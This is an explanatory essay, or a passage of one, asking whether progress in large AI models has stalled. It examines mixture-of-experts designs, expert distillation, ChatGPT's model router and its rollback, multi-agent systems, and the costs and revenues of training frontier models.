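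The argument is about memory speed. To generate one token, a dense model must read all its parameters from memory. SemiAnalysis estimates that a live assistant should produce up to about 33 tokens per second to keep up with fast readers. At that rate, a dense model with a trillion two-byte parameters must read about 67 terabytes per second for a single user. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the newest at the time, could not do this, and SemiAnalysis put the practical limit for such a system at around 300 billion feed-forward parameters. Yet OpenAI was serving a model with more than a trillion parameters at human reading speed on older chips. According to SemiAnalysis, this was possible because the model read only some of its parameters for each token.

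The saving is smaller when a server handles many users at once. Their tokens together are routed to most of the experts, so the chips have to read most of the parameters, though each token still takes less arithmetic.

SemiAnalysis agrees with Hotz on one point, writing that dense models "will not scale further". But it attributes this limit to the cost of running them, and it expects companies to build supercomputers worth over a hundred billion dollars to train still larger models. Its evidence is no firmer than his, since it says it gathered its information from many sources but does not name them.

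The controlled comparisons are better evidence against Hotz's inference because they don't depend on what OpenAI did. In Li and colleagues' experiments, mixtures beat dense models even at 50 million active parameters. That is thousands of times smaller than one part of the rumoured GPT-4, and far below any size at which larger models might have stopped improving. If the design is better at that size, a laboratory would want it whether or not scaling still worked, so we can infer almost nothing about scaling from its use in GPT-4.

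A narrower version of Hotz's claim holds up. Dense models may well no longer be worth their price, since a laboratory that can reach the same loss with a seventh of the arithmetic has little reason to train a larger dense model. But the laboratory can spend what it saves on a larger mixture. Moonshot did this with K3, which has nearly three times as many parameters as K2 and uses more than three times as many on each token. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), an essay on a research blog, describes mixtures as a way to remove an obstacle to scaling. It puts the largest dense models in the hundreds of billions of parameters and the largest sparse ones at around ten trillion, though it gives no source for the second figure.

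### Training the parts separately

Some researchers have built models in roughly the way Hotz described. In *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022), a team from the University of Washington and Meta started with a partly trained model and trained copies of it, each on a different domain of text, such as legal or medical writing. The copies exchanged nothing during training, because the team wanted to avoid the constant communication between machines that a single large run requires. Afterwards the team combined the copies, either by averaging their predictions or by averaging their parameters into one model. With 64 domains, the combined system matched a single dense model trained with 2.5 times as much compute. Copies trained on random portions of the text did not do well, so the benefit depended on specialisation.

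*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), also from Meta, turns the separate copies into a mixture of experts. The researchers trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then placed the copies' feed-forward networks side by side as experts, averaged the remaining parameters and trained the whole model further so that the gate could learn where to send each token. The method therefore splits only the middle of training and ends with a joint phase. It balanced accuracy and compute better than merging the copies without the joint phase, or building a mixture first and training it all together. The researchers' reasons for training the copies separately include the communication that a large synchronised run requires and the risk that one broken chip will halt it.

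FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2025, is instead designed to let organisations contribute to a model without sharing their text. Each organisation trains an expert on its own data alongside a fixed public model and hands over only the expert. The experts can then be combined without joint training, and an organisation can later withdraw its expert. In the institute's tests, with models of up to 37 billion parameters, the combined model outperformed a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same compute. If that held for much larger models, separate training could give a laboratory running short of text access to more.

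These results show that one synchronised run is not always the most efficient use of a given amount of compute. They don't show that larger runs fail. All three methods start with a model already trained in the ordinary way, and they were tried on models far smaller than DeepSeek-V3 or K3.

### Specialists that teach one model

At the largest scale, laboratories have split post-training into separate parts. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company started from one general model and independently trained specialists in areas such as coding, search, mathematics and safety. It trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Xiaomi then used distillation to transfer the specialists' abilities into a single student model.

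The student learns from its own attempts. For example, it writes an answer to a mathematics problem, and the mathematics specialist computes its own probability for each token of that answer. If the student gave a token a probability of 20 per cent and the specialist gives it 60 per cent, training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 5 per cent, training makes it less likely. The student thus gets a correction on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning might give it one score for the whole answer.

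Other laboratories use variants of this method. *Motif 3* (2026) reports seven specialists, which scored only the tokens that the student had written. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten specialists, and its student learned from their probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) first merges the specialists' parameters to create the student, then has the same specialists teach it. Merging is possible because the specialists all descend from one base model and have the same structure.

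The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains the split in terms of the balance between skills. Each of its twelve specialists is best in its own domain but "neither balanced nor deployable alone", and the aim is to combine them without losing ability in one domain to gain it in another. Each answer goes to only one specialist, so adding specialists does not increase the computation needed for distillation. Twelve models of 250 billion parameters do not fit on the accelerators together, so the developers kept copies in ordinary memory and loaded one at a time.

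To find out whether the split saves compute, a laboratory would have to compare the student with a model trained on all the domains in one reinforcement learning run, and include the specialists' training in the student's compute. Even a large saving would apply only to post-training, because the specialists all start from a pretrained model. Users still receive a single model at the end.

Laboratories can also combine this method with a larger pretraining run. According to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of Moonshot's technical report, the company increased the total size of its pretrained model from 1.04 to 2.78 trillion parameters for K3, then trained specialists for three domains at three levels of reasoning effort and distilled them into one model. Moonshot's reason for doing both, according to the summary, was that if open laboratories kept adding reinforcement learning to models of about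 the same size, their results might converge while the leading closed models moved further ahead.

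## Why do laboratories combine several models in one product?

People ask ChatGPT for both synonyms and mathematical proofs, which need very different amounts of computation. A product that combines several models can match the computation to the request. Other products run several models, or several copies of one model, on the same request, which takes more computation but can improve the answer. In both kinds of product, each part is a complete model that could answer by itself, unlike the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

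### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described the new ChatGPT as a "unified system". An efficient model answered most questions, and a second model, GPT-5 thinking, handled harder ones by writing out intermediate reasoning steps before answering. A router chose between the two for each request, based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, whether the answer required tools, and any explicit instruction such as "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limits, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over.

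OpenAI kept training the router on data about when people switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and whether the answers were correct. If people often switched after asking a certain kind of question, the router had probably been misjudging such questions.

Before GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default, users chose from a menu of models that included GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 replaced these, and its router only automated the choice. Commentators who saw GPT-5 as a retreat from one large model to several overlooked the earlier menu.

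In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it planned to integrate the abilities of these models into a single model "in the near future". This suggests that the company had not given up on single models. But the plan was about combining quick and slow answers, and OpenAI did not say how large the combined model would be.

### What became of the router

According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, some users at first found the router opaque and complained that it did not always pick the most capable version of GPT-5. Some suspected OpenAI of steering expensive requests towards cheaper models. OpenAI responded by letting users choose a fast or a thinking mode, with the router as a third option called Auto.

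OpenAI also used the router for safety. It sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those in which a user showed signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) report that in October 2025 the company began sending them to the quick model for a faster response, having improved that model to handle them equally well. Neither decision depended on the size of OpenAI's largest model.

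On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to its cheap Go plan. These users then got the quick model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they asked for reasoning. OpenAI presented this in its release notes as a way to "maximize choice". *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that OpenAI made the change because the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, who preferred speed to better answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

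The router had probably raised OpenAI's costs for these users, because it sent many more of them to reasoning models, which use more computation than models that answer quickly. A router saves a lot of money if users would otherwise have sent everything to the best model, but most free users had never switched from the default.

Paying customers kept the router longer. In March 2026, OpenAI moved it from the main menu into a settings panel, and on 14 September the company ended automatic switching from quick answers to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers. ChatGPT could still switch models for safety reasons.

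Meanwhile, OpenAI was merging its models. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, could already do some light reasoning on harder questions. GPT-5.4 absorbed OpenAI's separate line of programming models in March 2026, and the company's Romain Huet confirmed that there was "no separate coding line anymore" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In August, almost a year after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that one model now gave Plus and Pro users both instant answers and deeper reasoning. These users set the amount of reasoning with a slider. A single model can do both because it can write a short or a long chain of reasoning with the same parameters.

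OpenAI has combined quick and slow answers in one model, but it still offers models of different capability and price. In early December 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed GPT-6.2 for every thinking level from Instant to Extra High, and GPT-6 Astra for the Pro level. Free users got the cheaper Luna model. ChatGPT automatically switched subscribers on the $200 Pro plan to an older model when they used up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. Business customers could still let ChatGPT decide when to think for longer. Most of the choices that the router once made now depend on the user's plan and slider setting.

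Neither the introduction of OpenAI's router nor its removal is good evidence about the returns to scale. OpenAI introduced the router while its pretraining loss was barely improving and retired it for most paying customers after the loss had begun to fall faster, which might seem to support the sceptics. But it had withdrawn the router from free users before that improvement began, apparently because those users disliked waiting.

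### What a router can save

List prices give a rough idea of how much customers save by using a cheaper model for some tasks instead of the best model for everything. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists Astra, the company's most capable model, at $8 per million input tokens (the text a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens (the text it writes). Sol, the model for everyday work, costs a quarter as much, at $2 and $10, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*.

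Suppose a company has a million requests, each with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. A request costs 2.8 cents on Astra (0.8 cents for input and 2 cents for output) and 0.7 cents on Sol. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the requests are easy, meaning Sol answers them as well as Astra, and that the router misclassifies a tenth of the easy requests and a tenth of the hard ones. Easy requests sent needlessly to Astra then make up 8 per cent of the total, and hard requests sent to Sol make up 2 per cent.

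| Arrangement | Share sent to Astra | Total cost | Saving | Hard requests sent to Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to Astra | 100% | $28,000 | | 0 |
| Perfect router | 20% | $11,200 | 60% | 0 |
| Router with 10% errors | 26% | $12,460 | 55.5% | 20,000 |
| Everything to Sol | 0% | $7,000 | 75% | 200,000 |

The errors add only $1,260 to the bill. Their main harm is that 20,000 people get a worse answer. If all of them notice and ask again on Astra, the bill rises by another $560, and the saving is still more than half.

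A router can save money even if larger models keep improving. Suppose OpenAI's next flagship solves many problems that Astra can't and costs twice as much. Sending every request to it would cost $56,000, while the same error-prone router would cut the bill by 65 per cent, to $19,740. As long as most requests remain easy, a router saves more as the best model becomes more expensive. A laboratory that expected to keep building larger models would therefore have a good reason to develop a router.

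These figures are what customers pay, and OpenAI's own costs may differ. They also assume that both models use the same number of tokens, which is often wrong. In the previous generation, OpenAI's list price per token for GPT-6 Astra was two and a half times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Willison quotes the testing company Artificial Analysis as finding that the two cost about the same on its index of coding tasks at their highest settings, so Astra must have used far fewer tokens. If Sol needed two and a half times as many tokens as Astra in the example above, the error-prone router would save only about 28 per cent.

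Switching models in the middle of a conversation can cost more than staying with the expensive one. A model needs the whole conversation so far to answer each new message. Providers store its calculations on the earlier text and charge much less for reusing them ($0.40 per million tokens on Astra), but another model can't use them, so it has to read everything from the beginning.

If a conversation on Astra is 20,000 tokens long and the next answer will be 500 tokens, staying with Astra costs 0.8 cents for the conversation and 2 cents for the answer, or 2.8 cents in total. Moving to Sol costs 4 cents for the conversation and 0.5 cents for the answer, or 4.5 cents in total. A router based only on the difficulty of the latest question would make the mistake of switching to Sol. A single model with adjustable thinking can avoid this, which is a practical argument for merging models that doesn't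 depend on how good the largest one is.

### When customers do the routing

Companies that buy access to AI can also route their requests among models from several laboratories, where the price differences are larger. The newsletter Big Technology compares GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with Meta's Muse Spark, at $1.25 and $4.25. GPT-6 Astra thus costs 8 times as much for input and almost 12 times as much for output.

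Big Technology also reports figures from Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to businesses. The share of AI spending in Ramp's study that went to frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, fell from 53 per cent at the start of August 2026 to 45 per cent by the beginning of September. The newsletter attributes part of the shift to routers, which help buyers discover that cheaper models often do the job just as well. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, said that competition from other American models, not from Chinese or open-source ones, had weakened the prospects for revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic.

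One month is a short period, and Big Technology notes that the ratio has gone up and down before. Spending on frontier models may also have grown even though their share fell, which would be true if total spending grew by more than 18 per cent over the month. OpenAI did not start releasing GPT-6 Astra until 3 September, so the figures are weak evidence of demand for it.

If the shift lasts, it would support the claim that the best models are not worth their price for many tasks. That claim could be true even if each new flagship is much better than the last, because cheap models improve too. OpenAI says that in its own evaluation, GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra, its flagship from September, on a test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. If cheaper models can match a recent flagship within months, many buyers will have little reason to pay for the newest one, however good it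 is at harder work.

Laboratories count on premium prices to recover the cost of their largest models, so a lasting shift by customers to cheaper models could make the next large training run harder to finance.

### Several models on one task

A router sends each request to one model. Other systems use more computation on a single request by calling several models, or by calling one model many times. In *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) argued that developers increasingly got their best results from compound AI systems, which they defined as systems with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to a model, search engines and other tools.

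Zaharia and colleagues accepted that more compute predictably improves models, as the scaling laws describe. Their main argument was that in many applications, building a system around an existing model costs less for a better result. In their hypothetical example, the best available model solves 30 per cent of programming contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35 per cent. A system that has the existing model write many programs and tests each one might solve 80 per cent.

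Such a large gain is possible because each extra attempt adds another chance of success. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 per cent. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so five attempts help less than this. The system must also recognise the correct answer. It can check a program by running it on test cases, but no test that simple exists for a legal opinion or an essay.

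OpenAI has sold systems of this kind since the launch of GPT-5. GPT-5 pro used parallel computation to think for longer, and external experts preferred its answers to those of GPT-5 thinking on 67.8 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult prompts. Since October 2026, GPT-6 Pro has been able to run several agents at once on different parts of a task. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser.

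*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system built by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A lead agent plans the research and divides it among several subagents, which search at the same time. They report their findings to the lead agent, which decides whether more research is needed and then writes the answer. In one test, the task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The multi-agent system split the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while a single agent searched for them one by one and failed.

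The lead agent was Claude Opus 4, and the subagents were Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model. On Anthropic's internal research tests, this system did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 working alone. Some of that advantage must have come from using more tokens. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times what a single agent uses.

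Anthropic's own analysis suggests that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens, and therefore enough computation, on a problem. On BrowseComp, a test in which agents look for information that is hard to find online, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance by itself. One model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, but several agents can each read a different part of the material. The company added that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for tasks in which every agent needs the same information or the parts depend heavily on each other.

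### Different models or more computation?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether teamwork itself helps. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, design and task. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, discussed the task with each other, or did both. All systems had the same tools and a comparable token budget, so a team could not do better just by using more tokens.

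The results depended on the task. A team with a coordinator did 80.9 per cent better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could study revenue, costs and market conditions separately. On web browsing, the best design gained only 9.2 per cent. Every type of team did between 39 and 70 per cent worse than a single agent at planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before. Under a fixed budget, agents that message each other have fewer tokens left to work on the problem.

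The researchers also estimated that teams of agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 when the agents worked independently, because their results went unchecked, and by a factor of 4.4 when a coordinator checked them.

These teams divided the work, but in a mixture of agents, each model answers the whole question and another model combines the drafts into a final answer. Despite the similar name, this is different from a mixture of experts, because the models are separate and exchange ordinary text. The original version used drafts from several different models, on the theory that they would make up for each other's weaknesses.

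*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) tested that theory by taking all the drafts from the single best model. This version beat the mixed one by 6.6 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, and by an average of 3.8 per cent on several other tests, including mathematics and programming. Different models produced more varied drafts, but the weaker ones lowered the average quality, which mattered more than variety. Mixing could still help when the models were about equally good and had different strengths. In most cases, though, the benefit came from writing several drafts and combining them.

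The Japanese company Sakana AI found a clearer benefit from variety in 2025. Its system repeatedly chooses whether to start a new attempt at a puzzle or improve an old one, and which model to use. Sakana tried it on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must work out a visual rule from a few examples. With up to 250 model calls per puzzle, repeated attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini solved 23 per cent. Sakana's system solved 27.5 per cent with the same model, and over 30 per cent when it could also use models from Google and DeepSeek. In some cases, a model solved a puzzle by using another model's wrong answer as a hint.

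Better search thus accounted for more than half the improvement over simple repetition, and mixing models accounted for the rest. The comparison scored all three systems leniently, counting a puzzle as solved if any of the 250 attempts was correct. A real user would also need a way to identify the correct attempt.

### What happens when the base model improves

Systems that make repeated attempts at a task benefit from better base models, so they do more than compensate for a stall in those models' progress. In the example from Zaharia and colleagues, raising the success rate per attempt from 30 to 50 per cent raises the success rate over five attempts from 83 to 97 per cent. It also reduces the number of attempts needed for an 80 per cent chance of success from five to three, so the better model makes the system cheaper to run if the price per attempt stays the same.

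Anthropic similarly found that its agents improved more when it replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4 than when it doubled the older model's token budget. A laboratory with a good multi-agent system therefore still gains from a better base model.

But teams of agents don't always become more useful as models improve. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks in a test, adding more agents tended to help little or make the results worse. A stronger model leaves fewer problems for other agents to fix, but the agents still have to be coordinated. On tasks like these, a laboratory would have more reason to build teams if its models had stopped improving than if they were improving quickly.

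A stall in pretraining could be one motive for combining agents, but we can't infer a stall from the design. OpenAI, for example, added parallel agents to GPT-6 Pro in the same year that its pretraining loss began to fall faster.

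## Has training one large model become too expensive?

The final training run of a frontier model probably costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but that is a small part of what its laboratory spends. By late 2026 at least one laboratory, Anthropic, earned enough to pay for much larger runs. However, spending the same money elsewhere might improve its models more. OpenAI seems to have faced this choice between a larger run and other spending with GPT-5.

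### What one run costs

"The cost of training a model" can refer to very different sums. The narrowest covers only chip time for the final run, which produces the released model. Broader figures can include the many experiments before that run, some of which fail, as well as models the company never releases and researchers' pay. A company that buys its own chips also pays up front for hardware that will last for years, although one run occupies it for only a few months. After the release, the company also pays for running the model for users.

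*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the amortized cost of training, which spreads the price of the hardware over its useful life. For the models that used the most compute, this cost had grown 2.4-fold per year since 2016, or about 80-fold every five years. The largest items for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were chips and staff, at tens of millions of dollars each, while energy made up 2 to 6 per cent of the cost. If the trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

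Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's computing power, later estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, using evidence that included satellite images of the data centre. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values near the middle of these ranges, such as 63,000 chips for 122 days at $2.12, give a cost of about $390 million. The lowest values give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion.

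### Most research computing is not the final run

Journalists saw a breakdown of 2024 spending that OpenAI had given investors. It listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving, and $1 billion for research compute, with the last figure spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which would mean OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute that year and $5 billion on research and development in total. The final training runs of all the models OpenAI released from that work, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, cost about $500 million, roughly a tenth of the total. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

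These numbers are unaudited, and they rely on projections for the last quarter because the documents date from September 2024. But OpenAI's revenue for the year was around $3.7 billion, enough to pay for its final training runs seven times over, though not for the research around them.

As at OpenAI, final training runs took a minority of research compute spending at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed that spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the arithmetic used to train each released model, then converts it into chip-hours and dollars. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million in research compute spending and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. Both companies spent far less than OpenAI. The estimates have wide error bars, and without its video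 models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 per cent. The shares also measure spending rather than arithmetic. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic.

If OpenAI had spent twice as much on its final training runs in 2024 and changed nothing else, its research computing would have cost only a tenth more. But a larger run also requires larger experiments, because engineers need to know which ideas still work at the new size. Scaling up therefore costs more than the run itself, though nobody outside the laboratories knows how much more.

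### What the laboratories earn

The best evidence on whether a laboratory can earn such sums back is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, before its public share offering. For OpenAI, there is a leaked financial statement for 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained the statement and the Financial Times verified it.

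| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.07 billion | $4.6 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Operating costs | $34 billion | $12.65 billion | $16.98 billion |
| Operating loss | $20.92 billion | about $8 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Costs per dollar of revenue | $2.60 | $2.75 | $1.04 |

OpenAI's figures come from press reports of an audited statement. US rules require a filing like Anthropic's to include audited annual accounts but allow unaudited accounts for part of a year, so the 2025 column should be more reliable than the last column. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* gives Anthropic's annual figures. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives the half-year operating loss, and adding that to revenue gives the half-year costs.

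Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but this is a poor measure of the price of AI because $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge. The charge arose mainly because the company had become more valuable, which raised the value of the notes that investors can swap for its shares. In the second quarter, Anthropic made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion.

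Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down Anthropic's computing bill, which rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later. Serving paying customers accounted for $2.38 billion of the later figure. Subtracting that and an estimate for free users leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The $5.93 billion is a journalists' estimate, because Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it splits the cost. R&D World puts the company's total research and development expense at $9.74 billion, which would leave at most about $3.8 billion for staff and everything else.

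None of these figures is for the final training runs alone. If those runs took the same share of research computing at Anthropic as at the three companies above, they cost about $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion in six months, or roughly 4 to 8 per cent of revenue. This is a guess based on other companies' shares in earlier years, but even if the true cost were double, revenue would cover it many times over.

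The answer would have been different a year earlier. Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2025, and 85 cents in the first half of 2026. Margins improved partly because customers wanted more computing than the company had. It says this kept its chips busy and raised its revenue per dollar of compute from $0.40 to $2.08 in little more than a year. It warns that margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue to go with it.

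Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's named computing contracts at about $800 billion in total, and estimates that the five largest will cost $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that pace. The $800 billion includes both firm obligations and spending that Anthropic could still avoid. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites an earlier Reuters report of at least $518 billion over a decade, of which the company must pay about 80 per cent whether it uses the capacity or not. The contracts cover serving models as well as training them, so whether they pay off depends on demand for AI in general. If that demand falls short, Anthropic would have much less to spend on large training runs.

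OpenAI is also increasing its spending on compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the company's committed compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had trained each earlier GPT model with far more compute than the last. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern, its pretraining would have taken about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had completed the GPT-4.5 run months earlier, so GPT-5's probable decrease in compute doesn't support the complaint by TensorOpera's co-founder that OpenAI was unable to train a very large model.

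Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to how little compute it took to improve a model through post-training. Until 2024, most laboratories used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more post-training compute effectively by training models to reason at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that a model with the new post-training could match an older one with ten times as much pretraining compute, though the figure varies with the test.

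Suppose a laboratory spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, and that each tripling of either budget improves the model by the same amount. Tripling pretraining costs an extra $40 million, while tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million. A second tripling of post-training, from $6 million to $18 million, costs $12 million, still less than tripling pretraining. A third costs $36 million, nearly as much as tripling pretraining, so by then the laboratory should be scaling up both.

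Pretraining never stopped working in this example. A larger run would have lowered the loss as the scaling law predicts, but for a while other ways to improve the model were cheaper. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow similarly argues that GPT-4.5 kept up with the pretraining trend, and that most frontier models were smaller than GPT-4 because researchers could get better performance for far less money in other parts of training.

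OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks the company had too little time. Post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and the tasks and data for it take time to prepare. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI doubts this mattered much, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

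OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably cost more in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though its training run was smaller. All this is inference from outside the company, but it fits the facts better than the idea that OpenAI ran out of money for training.

In the same essay, Epoch AI predicted that the cheap gains would not last. By one estimate, labs could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would soon make it a large share of the total training cost. GPT-6 would then probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, unless labs ran short of good text or suitable post-training tasks.

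OpenAI's larger budget for 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but the money could also have gone to experiments or running models for users. The evidence is clearer for Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose published size implies about three times as much arithmetic per training token as its predecessor. Such comparisons may become harder if a laboratory uses a large model to write training text for a small one, because it isn't obvious whether the small model's training compute should include the large model's.

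### When is a larger run worth its price?

A larger training run pays for itself if its expected extra revenue, after the costs of serving and selling the model, exceeds the extra cost of development. Suppose a laboratory can spend either $500 million or $5 billion on its next final run, and the larger run also needs $1.5 billion of additional experiments, making it $6 billion more expensive in total. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the laboratory would need $9.1 billion of extra revenue to break even before a newer model replaces this one.

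| Yearly revenue with the smaller model | Time until a newer model replaces it | Rise in revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| $4.6 billion | 1 year | 198% |
| $60 billion | 1 year | 15% |
| $60 billion | 6 months | 30% |

The first row uses Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and the other two use a figure slightly below its revenue pace in the third quarter of 2026. All three rows have the same run and the same improvement, but only the larger business has a realistic chance of earning the money back. The first row even overstates how much the smaller business keeps, because in early 2025 Anthropic kept just 2 cents per dollar by the same measure. So a run that is too expensive one year can be a sensible investment the next, even if the scaling law hasn't changed.

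If the laboratory thinks the larger run has only an even chance of producing a better model, a success has to bring in twice as much to justify the run, and the 15 per cent in the second row becomes 30. Competition makes the run easier to justify, because the gain should be measured against the revenue the laboratory would have if it did not upgrade. If its customers would otherwise leave for a rival, the revenue it keeps by upgrading counts as a gain.

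The laboratory should improve post-training first if that would raise revenue by the same 15 per cent for $1 billion, even though the larger run would pass this test and make a profit. OpenAI was probably in this position in 2025.

When chips are scarce, a training run costs a laboratory more than it spends on the run. A chip used for three months of training can't serve customers during that time, so the laboratory also loses the sales it could have made. Anthropic earned nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on serving in the first half of 2026, while it was turning customers away. That average overstates the loss if those customers would have paid less, but a laboratory short of chips could reasonably postpone a larger run it would otherwise carry out.

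### Does a lead in spending last?

A rise of 15 or 30 per cent is plausible only if customers will pay for the difference between the best model and a cheaper one. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson of MIT argue that this difference will shrink however much the leaders spend. They compare two developers that start with the same budget. One continues to spend $1,000 on every training run, while the other, a frontier developer, raises its spending 3.6-fold a year. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and better methods make that arithmetic 2.8 times as effective. As a result, effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year for the first developer and 14-fold for the frontier developer.

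The paper then uses a scaling law of the Chinchilla type, in which the reducible loss is 1070 × C^−0.155, to turn compute into loss. Working through the formula gives these figures:

| Year | Frontier spending per run | Reducible loss, $1,000 model | Reducible loss, frontier model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
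| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then closes, even though the frontier developer is by then spending hundreds of thousands of times as much. It closes because both models approach the same floor, which leaves the leader less and less to gain. With the older exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, the gap peaks after about a decade.

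The paper's evidence from real models is mixed. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly caught up with the best on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. But when Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow.

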